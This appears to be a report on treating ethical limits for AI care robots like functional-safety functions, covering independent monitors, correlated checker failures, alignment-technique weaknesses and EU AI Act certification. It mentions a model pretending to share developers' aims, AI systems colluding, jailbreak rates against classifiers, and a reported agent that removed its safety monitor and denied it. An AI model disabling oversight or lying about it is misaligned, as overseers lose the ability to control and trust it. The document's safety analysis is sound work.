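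The experiment was designed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Even a perfect score on 30 commands would barely have supported the claim that the failure rate is below one in ten. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so a carmaker would have to test again.

### Four tiers of ethical risk

Ethical risk can also be graded without failure rates. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024), a white paper from the University of Bonn, does this for six principles: fairness, privacy, safety and robustness, sustainability, transparency, and truthfulness. For each principle, it gives criteria and examples for placing an AI system in one of four risk tiers taken from the European Union's AI Act (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable). A higher tier calls for more rigour in meeting the catalogue's requirements,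 but in the top tier the only requirement is to terminate the system.

These tiers are similar to SILs for software, since both set how much care developers should take. A team could classify a robot for people with dementia as high risk for truthfulness and test its statements more thoroughly than a film-recommending robot's, without knowing how many lies per thousand conversations are tolerable. Corrêa and Mönig argue that ethics has no easy yes-or-no answers and that requirements must account for the setting, which suits a broad tier better than a number.

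But a tier describes the risk of an application, not how well a safeguard performs. Two robots in the high tier could differ tenfold in how often they mislead their users. A buyer can learn from the tier how seriously the maker ought to take truthfulness, but not how truthful the robot is. A buyer can learn more about the product itself from the transparency levels in IEEE 7001, though they don't include a failure rate either.

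Coercion fits the catalogue less well than deception or secret monitoring, which come under truthfulness and privacy. The closest principle is autonomy, but Corrêa and Mönig treat that as one of four broad foundations for the rest, so coercion has no tiers of its own. A team could write some, perhaps based on how dependent the users are and whether they can easily leave the room. The team can find out both of these before the robot is in use, unlike a failure rate.

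### Constraints that could carry a level

An ethical constraint can have a safety integrity level (SIL) if its designers can reduce it to an event that simple devices can detect and an action they can take. The designers must also accept a wider definition of harm than the standard's, and somebody must set the target.

| Constraint | What counts as a failure | Could it have a SIL? |
|---|---|---|
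| The camera has power only while its light is on | Power without light | Yes |
| The robot gives no more reminders that day once the user presses a "no" button | Another reminder | Yes |
| The robot keeps a metre away from the doorway after a refusal | Coming closer than a metre | Yes, if its position sensors are good enough |
| The robot stops when the user says no aloud | Carrying on after what reviewers agree was a refusal | Perhaps SIL 1, for stated users and a model that doesn't change |
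| The robot does not deceive the user | Disputed | No |
| The robot does not coerce the user | Disputed | No |

The level applies to the whole function, from detecting the refusal to stopping the reminders. The draft standard can be applied to part of a safety function, but it gives no final SIL for a part alone. If the robot misses one spoken refusal in 20, the complete function fails about one time in 20, even with a reminder counter built to SIL 3.

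The "no" button shows that designers can sometimes remove the vagueness instead of trying to measure it. "Not now" may or may not be a refusal, but it is clear whether a button has been pressed, and engineers know how to make one that works 999 times in 1,000. They could put one on the robot and another on a pendant, so that the user doesn't have to get up. But someone with dementia may forget what the button is for, and would still depend on the robot to understand speech.

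## Can an ethical constraint be independent of the AI it limits?

A "no" button works even if the care robot has badly misread its user. A second language model that screens the robot's sentences before it speaks them might misread the user in the same way. It would then give that user no more protection than the robot's own model, even though it runs as a separate program.

### When a tenth of the failures share a cause

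Suppose two checkers read everything the robot is about to say, and each misses 1 lie in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same lie 1 time in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that makes the other checker miss too, such as a turn of phrase that neither can interpret. These shared misses have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other misses coincide by chance, which adds (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so about 1,080 out of a million lies would reach the user instead of 100.

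| Share of each checker's misses that have a common cause | Lies that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 900 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Making each checker more accurate may not help much. The fault they share accounted for more than nine in ten of the lies that got through, so removing every other fault would still leave the pair missing 1 lie in 1,000.

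Engineers call the shared fraction of failures beta. For hardware, they estimate it by asking whether the two devices have separate cables, different designs and different maintenance staff. The equivalent questions for two language models are much harder to identify.

### What a checker has to understand

A checker for deception needs more information than a pressure switch, which acts on a single reading. Suppose a user who had a bad reaction to some tablets last year is reluctant to take them, and the robot says, "Most people take these without any trouble." The sentence is true but misleading. To catch it, the checker needs the user's history, and it has to interpret the conversation and predict what the user will conclude.

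The only checkers good enough to check a language model are likely to be other language models of about the same ability, which tend to have similar blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They did so substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture, and more accurate models also shared wrong answers more often. A robot maker who replaces a weak checker with a strong one may therefore get a checker that makes fewer errors but is less independent of the model it checks. The pair could still miss fewer lies overall.

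These results can't supply the beta in the calculation above, because they describe what happens once two models have both failed, not how often they fail together. A developer could measure how often two checkers fail together by planting 10,000 lies in test conversations. If each checker missed 100 lies and their failures were independent, they would share about one miss. Eleven shared misses would suggest a beta of about 0.1. As with trials of the robot itself, the result would depend on the quality of the test cases and the people judging them.

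A second copy of the same model might catch some mistakes that the robot missed, if it reads the robot's words as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they would correct if the same errors came from someone else. The average gap was 64.5 per cent, on a measure where zero means that a model corrects both equally well. Two commercial models of the time had smaller gaps, 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

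But those were errors in reasoning and fact that the models had the knowledge to correct. If a model has never learned that "I'll see how I feel" is how a particular user says no, a copy of it won't recognise the refusal either. The experiment also doesn't cover a model that misleads someone to achieve its goal.

Giving the checker different information may help more than giving it a different name or developer. For example, a checker could compare each statement about the tablet with the pharmacy's record, which the robot can't edit. It would still need to understand language but would no longer depend on the robot's account of the facts.

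### Limits that a simple device can check

Supporters of separate ethical functions can reply that many useful limits don't require a checker to understand anything. A payment system can stop a robot from spending more than £50 a week, whatever it is buying. A motor controller can cap its speed. A network can block messages to the daughter's phone until the user presses a button, which protects a confidence without judging whether the robot has a good reason to break it.

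Designers can sometimes simplify a difficult limit by giving the robot less freedom. For instance, they could let it talk about medicine only in sentences that a pharmacist has approved. A short program could then check each sentence against the list, which would prevent the robot from inventing a falsehood about the tablet, such as calling it a vitamin. The robot could still mislead by choosing the wrong approved sentence, and it would be a duller companion.

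Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make the general case for this approach. They work at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and presented the paper at ESREL, a European safety and reliability conference. They think researchers put too much effort into proving that an AI is safe, when it is often enough to use an AI safely. A safe AI needs the same level of assurance as any other safety-critical software. That assurance is very hard to provide for deep neural networks, and the restrictions it requires may remove the abilities that made the AI worth using.

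Winther and Fredriksen illustrate this with a car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use AI because another function, collision avoidance, keeps the car safe when they err. Collision avoidance could use lidar or radar with simple rules. To keep the car in its lane, engineers could bury a cable in the road for the car's sensors to detect. Winther and Fredriksen call the example simplified, and it is, since installing the cable would require digging up roads. They also accept that AI may sometimes be the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

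The main design starts from a plant that already has an ordinary controller and an independent safety function. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor, and leave the safety function unchanged. In each cycle of the control loop, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects either the AI or the ordinary controller to run the next cycle. If the AI behaves badly, the ordinary controller takes over, and if that isn't enough, the safety function shuts the plant down. The AI's mistakes then reduce the plant's running time but don't endanger anyone.

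To argue that the plant is still safe, the engineers only have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. They don't need to know how the AI works, so it can keep learning while the plant runs. That is a considerable advantage for a robot that should adapt to its user.

Where no independent safety function exists, the monitor and the old controller have to provide the safety themselves. The engineers then have to support three claims:

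- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the system safe from that point on.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the system changes slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

The paper covers physical systems and not interaction between people and AI, so it doesn't claim to solve the care robot's problem, but the comparison is still informative. The second claim is fairly easy to support, because the robot could have an "old controller", such as a recorded voice that gives one reminder and then stops. Engineers can support the third with ordinary separation. The first claim is the obstacle, because a lie takes effect as soon as the user believes it, and no sensor can detect that belief.

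Somebody could check the user's beliefs more slowly, such as a pharmacist who phones once a week to ask what each tablet is for. This would monitor the robot's effect on the user, much as Winther and Fredriksen's monitor is applied to the plant rather than to the AI's output. The check would share almost no failures with the robot. But it could only reveal a deception after it had happened, so it would help correct lies but not prevent them.

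### Seven techniques with overlapping weaknesses

Developers of general-purpose AI can't rely only on spending limits and buttons, so they combine several ways of training a model to behave well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far such techniques would fail under the same conditions. It first compares two extremes for ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion times. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

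Dung and Mai consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety, which is often a loss of performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude, so one that should check another doesn't.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
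- Judging a piece of work turns out not to be much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

They then judge which of these conditions threaten each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
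| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
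| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models, but five of the seven conditions could undermine all three. A developer who used all three would therefore have fewer than three effective layers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these conditions, but they are expensive and nobody has yet built a leading model with them.

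Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In Dung and Mai's table, only the last condition clearly threatens both, so Dung and Mai recommend research on whether the two techniques can work together. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI. It also matters for the care robot, because a robot that was honest with test users might behave differently with a user unlike any of them.

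The sixth condition generalises the competence problem. If recognising a misleading sentence takes about as much skill as writing one, a technique that relies on someone judging the robot's sentences becomes unreliable when the robot gets good at persuasion.

In layered protection, a less reliable checker can therefore be the better choice. The two checkers that shared a tenth of their misses let through 1 lie in 900. If the robot's maker replaced one of them with a cruder checker that missed 1 lie in 20, but whose misses were independent of the other's, only 1 lie in 2,000 would get through. Dung and Mai likewise recommend often favouring techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same way as the rest.

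Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement. Their table shows two threats to iterated amplification, for example, but their discussion adds two more, deception and collusion between the AIs that share a task. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions, so nobody can calculate a beta from the table. The analysis covers only ways of building and training a model and leaves out external monitors, the protections that functional safety depends on most. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that several kinds of training amount to several layers of protection, but little evidence of how much a separate monitor would add.

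### Three certified layers for an AI agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, concentrate on protections outside the model. They study agents, which are systems in which a language model makes plans and carries them out through software or a robot's body. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the information needed to judge its actions arrives at different times.

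In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model produces a plan, which passes through three layers:

1. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that forgets the water, enters a room during rest hours, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
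2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the present surroundings, and with how much freedom. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
3. The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water.

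If a lower layer finds a problem, it reports upwards and the user layer revises the plan.

Each layer comes with a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees, with a given probability, if the assumption holds. The first layer's guarantee is the second layer's assumption, and so on. Assessors can then certify each layer by its own methods and combine the results:

probability that the system is safe = (user layer works) × (operational layer works, given that the user layer did) × (functional layer works, given that both others did).

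If each of these probabilities were 0.99, the system would be safe about 97 per cent of the time, which is lower than the figure for any one layer. The three layers don't back each other up. For example, the layer that limits the arm's force can't detect that the robot is lying. The robot is therefore unsafe if any one layer fails, whereas the tank explodes only if both the trip and the relief valve fail.

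Common causes also have the opposite effect here. If all three layers failed on exactly the same 1 per cent of occasions, the robot would be safe 99 per cent of the time instead of 97. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model in several layers could make them fail together, and they treat this mainly as making their safety estimate too cautious, which is correct for their design. But it means that a good overall figure wouldn't show that the ethical check has any independent support, which someone worried about deception would want to know.

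They suggest two ways to separate the layers. The functional layer can use a model of physical movement that shares nothing with the language model, which makes it truly independent of that model. Different layers can also use different language models, but this provides less independence because the leading models share much of their training data and all the layers work from the same plan.

The argument that one layer isn't enough is convincing for a mobile robot. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent for safety. The agents did much worse on behaviour (30.4 per cent) than on content (68.4 per cent). Bensalem and colleagues say these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. Nobody can yet estimate the probabilities in the formula reliably, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it,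 and a new version of the language model would require new estimates.

The design also fits some ethical limits better than others. A plan shows in advance whether the cameras will be on in a bathroom, but not how a resident will answer when the robot offers water or what the robot will say next. Coercion and deception mostly arise after the plan has been approved, so the user layer would have to check the conversation as it happened, which would raise the competence problem again.

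### How AI companies limit their own models

OpenAI says it believes in "defense in depth", and the other leading companies also use more than one protection. These protections differ greatly in how independent they are of the model.

**Trained values.** In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

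In functional safety terms, both companies are improving the controller. This is worth doing, because a well-controlled tank seldom needs its safety trip, but a value inside the model fails whenever the model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and it may lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong thing. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. These failures are systematic, so they affect every copy of the model.

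**Fixed prohibitions.** Neither the Spec nor Anthropic's constitution gives the ban on deception its strictest status. The Spec has a few hard rules that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Truthfulness is a default, although only an explicit instruction can override it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution also has a short list of absolute limits, covering matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties. It treats honesty as close to an absolute limit but doesn't include it in the list.

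By contrast, according to Mowshowitz, the October version of OpenAI's rules puts more emphasis on the risk of exposing private personal information when it explains what the top level of rules is for. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects down to a level that users can override. In a process plant, engineers would have to revisit the hazard analysis after a change like that.

A hard rule for an AI works differently from a pressure trip, which is separate from the equipment it shuts down. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. The rule and the behaviour it limits are therefore in the same network. "Not overridable" means that the rule should take priority over other instructions, but no separate device enforces that priority.

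Microsoft published its own draft code for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is close to how a safety engineer would order priorities, preferring a machine that stops to one that finishes. But the draft was not yet in use for training, and it too describes how the model should behave, so it relies on the model to accept a shutdown, whereas a safety trip works without the controller's cooperation.

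A classifier is a separate model that reads what goes into or comes out of the main one and can block it, so it resembles an ethical governor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of one such system on 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get forbidden information, on subjects such as chemical weapons, out of a Claude model. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra conversation in 260, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

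Safety engineers ask for numbers like these, which cover both missed dangers and false alarms. They also allow a rough check on whether the classifiers are independent of the model. About 5 per cent of the prompts that got past the model alone (4.4 out of 86) also got past the classifiers. If the classifiers missed a much smaller share of the prompts that the model refused, the model and the classifiers would share a weakness.

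Unlike trained values, the classifiers are a separate component with the power to block. But they are still language models, and Anthropic trained them on examples that other language models had written from a list of rules. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are also much easier to define than a sentence that will mislead a particular patient, so a classifier for deception would probably do worse than the 4.4 per cent figure.

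The power to cut a model off is the measure closest to functional safety. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

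The automatic stop has a definite trigger, a definite action and a safe state, and a program can detect a network connection without interpreting the purpose of the model's actions. The 35-second halt has an equally clear action but depends on a person or another system noticing that something is wrong. It is fast enough to end a long research job but would be too slow for conversation, because a lie can take only five words and a robot speaking 150 words a minute would say almost 90 more before it stopped.

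Even a well-designed monitor protects nobody if the AI can switch it off. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Under the new Spec, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, which may make such cases rarer. A safety engineer would also put the monitor on a machine that the agent has no permission to change. This simple access limit works the same way whether the monitor is a counter or a language model. It can stop a robot from disabling its deception checker, but not from telling a lie that the checker misses.

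## Who may set the acceptable limit and issue the certificate?

A care robot could have a simple counter, on a separate chip, that blocks every reminder after the second. Even if the counter works perfectly, two might be the wrong limit. A family buying the robot may want to know who chose the limit and whether anyone outside the company has checked that the robot keeps to it.

The limit on how often a tank may burst comes from law, regulators and industry, and a separate assessor checks the trip against that figure. The assessor needs technical skill, but doesn't need the authority to decide how much danger the neighbours should accept. If there is no agreed limit for the robot, its assessor has to invent one or accept the maker's.

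### Who could choose the number

The user is the obvious person to set the limit on reminders. One user wants the robot to stop after a single "no", and another asks it to nag because they know they forget. A setting on the robot could respect both wishes. Privacy is partly similar, since people can agree to a camera in their own kitchen. But the camera also films the cleaner and the grandchildren, who may not have agreed to it. A user with advanced dementia may also be unable to give valid consent.

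Users can't settle fairness individually, because it concerns how the robot treats some people compared with others. Suppose the robot misunderstands refusals twice as often from people with a certain accent. Each user hears only their own conversations, so none of them would notice the difference. A regulator with data from thousands of homes could find it and decide whether to allow it.

An acceptable limit is even harder to set for dignity. Human dignity is inviolable under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a European regulator could hardly publish an acceptable rate of violations. It could ban particular practices, such as filming someone in the bath, but people would still disagree about which ones to ban.

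Legislators have the best claim to set limits for everyone, and they have set a few. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that this disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It limits one kind of deception, and an inspector can test compliance fairly easily by checking whether the robot disclosed that it was a machine when it phoned the pharmacy. But it doesn't stop the robot from calling a tablet a vitamin. Legislators don't have time to write a rule for every such statement, so they leave most of the detail to regulators, standards committees and companies.

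### What a certificate covers

The word "certified" can apply to a product, a process, a company's management system or a person. A family learns very different amounts about the robot in their home depending on which of these was certified.

| What an assessor certifies | Example | What the family learns |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A shutdown function that meets IEC 61508 | The tested version met stated requirements |
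| A process | A design project that followed IEEE 7000 | The team looked for people's values in an orderly way |
| A management system | A company that meets ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has rules and responsibilities for its AI work |
| A person | An ethicist with a recognised set of skills | Someone on the team knew the subject |

Standards for the lower rows of the table are further along than standards for ethical products. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists a published European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and an international standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. A standard on "AI-enhanced nudging", which could be directly relevant to the robot's reminders, is still in development.

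A product certificate is the strongest of the four because somebody has examined the product itself, but it is harder to issue for AI than for a pressure trip. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that nobody can read a trained model's reasoning as they would read a program, and that the model's behaviour depends on data that may contain errors or leave people out.

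Fresz and colleagues asked 15 experts from German-speaking countries whether explainable AI, methods for showing why a model produced an output, could solve the problem. The experts found these methods useful for catching biases and faults during development, but expected them to help much less with certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. All 15 came from the researchers' own professional networks, but their doubt seems reasonable. An explanation that highlights the word "later" in a user's reply may help an engineer fix a bug, but it can't show an assessor that the robot will recognise the next refusal.

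Software updates weaken a product certificate too. If the maker updates the robot every month, an assessor who tested January's version has tested only one of the 12 versions used that year. Fresz and colleagues mention a proposal for "dynamic certification", in which assessors approve a system for certain uses and settings and revise the list as testing continues. Assessors might first approve the robot for adults without dementia, then add other users after more trials.

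A certificate for a company's management system is more likely to remain valid after a software update than one for the robot itself, because the company's procedures stay the same. But a company can keep excellent records and still build a robot that bullies people. Certifying an ethicist gives even less assurance about the robot, since the company may ignore the ethicist's advice.

### An ethics mark and an assessment catalogue

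IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics has four criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* calls it a "global mark of ethical and trustworthy AI". IEEE-authorised assessors examine the AI system, and professionals can obtain a separate certificate.

Of the three bans in the care robot's case, secret monitoring falls under privacy and some deception falls under transparency, for instance if the robot hides that it reports to the daughter, but coercion has no obvious place among these criteria. A robot might explain itself clearly, keep its data safe, treat all its users alike and have a named manager responsible for it, and still press every one of them until they took the tablet. A family that saw the words "ethical and trustworthy" would probably assume that someone had checked for coercion.

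To judge what certification achieves, buyers would need to know how many systems failed the assessment and whether certified systems treat their users better than similar uncertified ones. The number of certificates issued wouldn't help much, because an easy test would also produce many.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, takes a broader approach. Written for developers and auditors, it divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Functional safety is one risk area within safety and security, so the tank's whole sequence falls within one part of a single dimension.

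The catalogue sets a fixed order of work. For each dimension, the team first establishes how much protection the application needs. In each risk area, it then analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for judging whether it has met them, and documents its measures. These measures can concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding system or later operation. The assessor judges each risk area, then the dimension as a whole, and finally compares the dimensions.

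That last comparison is useful for the care robot, whose objectives conflict. A camera that detects falls improves safety but intrudes on privacy, and separate safety and privacy assessors might each demand a change that worsened the other's result. The catalogue at least lets an assessor consider both together. It can't supply a common limit, though, because Poretschkin and colleagues think the right criteria depend heavily on the application. They contrast software that sorts job applications with software that inspects car bodies. An assessor can check that a team chose criteria suited to its product, but another team could choose different ones and defend them equally well.

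### One duty for safety and rights

The EU's AI Act goes further than either scheme because it is law. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must run a risk management process that covers health, safety and fundamental rights together. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on its functions and on how other product laws classify it.

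The Act states these duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for much of the detail. Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each standard and, if it finds that the text accurately reflects the law, has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the requirements.

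The most relevant standard for setting limits is CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May. Under the draft, a provider follows much the same steps as the tank's engineers, from finding hazards to evaluating the risk that remains after controls.

The provider also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies each have robots in 100,000 homes, and each user refuses a tablet twice a week. Each company's robots then meet about 10.4 million refusals a year. One company accepts coercion in 1 refusal out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 10,000. If both meet their own criteria exactly, the first company's robots coerce people 10,400 times a year and the second's 1,040 times, even though both companies could have followed every step of the draft.

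The companies aren't entirely free to choose the limit, because a provider has to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. Once one robot manages 1 in 10,000, the maker of the other will find 1 in 1,000 harder to defend. This could gradually tighten the limit without any authority having to set a number. But it works only if outsiders can learn the numbers, and it bases the limit on the industry's best current practice rather than on what people ought to accept, so nagging would be allowed if every robot on the market did it.

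Rights also fit awkwardly into a process built on probability and severity. An annex to the draft gives guidance on criteria for "interferences" with fundamental rights, a term from human rights law. European courts accept some interferences with privacy if they have a legal basis and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, but the ban on torture has no exceptions. Proportionality partly resembles the ALARP test, because both weigh a harm against the burden of avoiding it. But an engineer can defend a failure rate by showing that it is low enough, whereas the law requires a justification for the interference itself. A company that secretly records 1 user in 10,000 can't justify recording that user by pointing to the low rate.

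The draft clearly improves on IEC 61508 in one way. It adopts the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Secret recordings that nobody ever watched could therefore count as a serious incident if they broke such an obligation, even though they injured no one. A company can also count breaches of a legal duty more easily than it can score the harm to a user who never finds out.

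*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) compares the Act, then still a proposal, with IEC 61508. IEC 61508 has numerical targets and an outside assessment, while the proposed Act sorted systems into broad categories and relied more on declarations by the provider, with some of the information in a public database. Sovrano and Masetti concluded that IEC 61508 focuses on safety and the proposed Act on transparency. The final Act still lets providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists, so for those uses a company may choose the limit, test its own system against it and declare that it passed.

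### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

The standards were supposed to be ready before the duties began. The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to finish them, then extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. By July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 publications from the responsible committee and 35 more in development. The unfinished ones included the standards on risk management, human oversight, transparency, bias and cybersecurity.

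The first standard written to support the Act covers the provider's quality management system. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference. The first available presumption of conformity therefore concerns how a company organises its work. This is a sensible foundation, since a company without proper records can hardly show anything else, but the standard doesn't specify how many reminders are too many for the robot's user.

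EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. Mills reports that the uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, have 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

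Even the new dates leave companies little time. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on logging, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That is about six months before the first group of duties applies, and the Commission still has to review the text.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the consultation stage went well, with the committee addressing any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary, and national members and other interested parties can still take part in the consultation. The shortcut probably matters little for a standard on logging formats, but if a patients' group found a serious gap in a standard on risks to rights, companies could rely on the uncorrected text until the revision.

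### Should private bodies decide what risk to rights is acceptable?

Legal scholars disagree about how far private standards bodies should decide such questions. Critics accept that engineers on these bodies' committees should specify the format of a log file, but object when the committees decide how much intrusion or unfairness people must put up with, because voters didn't choose the members and can't remove them.

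Part of the complaint is about who takes part. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the standards bodies of 34 countries, and each country's experts typically meet in a national committee. Luxembourg's AI committee has 28 delegates, and Portail Qualité describes it as a platform for "Luxembourgish market players". That description is unlikely to make a care home resident feel invited, though one small country doesn't represent the whole system. Taking part also requires months of meetings, and a patients' charity often can't pay someone to attend them as a large company can.

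Secrecy is another problem. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). People have little chance of opposing a clause if they can't find out which companies argued for it.

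Defenders can answer that public bodies stay in charge, because the Commission requests the standards and reviews them before they gain legal effect. The proposal that Sovrano and Masetti studied also allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate, or where a fundamental right needed specific protection, and the final Act includes a version of that power. CEN and CENELEC have set up a task group on inclusiveness to involve more of the people affected. Somebody also has to turn "respect privacy" into instructions that a programmer can follow. Committees of experts can do this faster than a parliament, and can revise the result when the technology changes.

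The defenders are right that committees should do much of this work, but review by the Commission protects rights less than it appears to. Commission officials can check that a standard deals with every requirement in the law, but if the law gives no numerical limit, they can't use it to check whether the standard's limit is right.

Critics feared that a private committee would decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, but the committee's draft on risk management leaves that decision to each provider. Providers have less claim to make it than the committee had, because they profit from looser limits. A stricter procedure for writing standards wouldn't fix this. Legislators or regulators would have to set some limits themselves, at least for uses that people can't easily opt out of, or require providers to publish the limits they choose so that others can object.

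### Evaluation by outsiders

In November 2026 two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement on AI. They argue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They want Europe to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers. Lower-risk uses could advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

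They also recommend incident reporting and learning from failures and near misses. The tank's owner eventually corrects a wrong estimate this way, but ethical risk ratings mostly lack such feedback. If companies had to report each confirmed case of coercion, a regulator would have some basis for a limit after a few years. Reports would miss users who never realised the robot had pressured them, so the regulator would also need its own checks.

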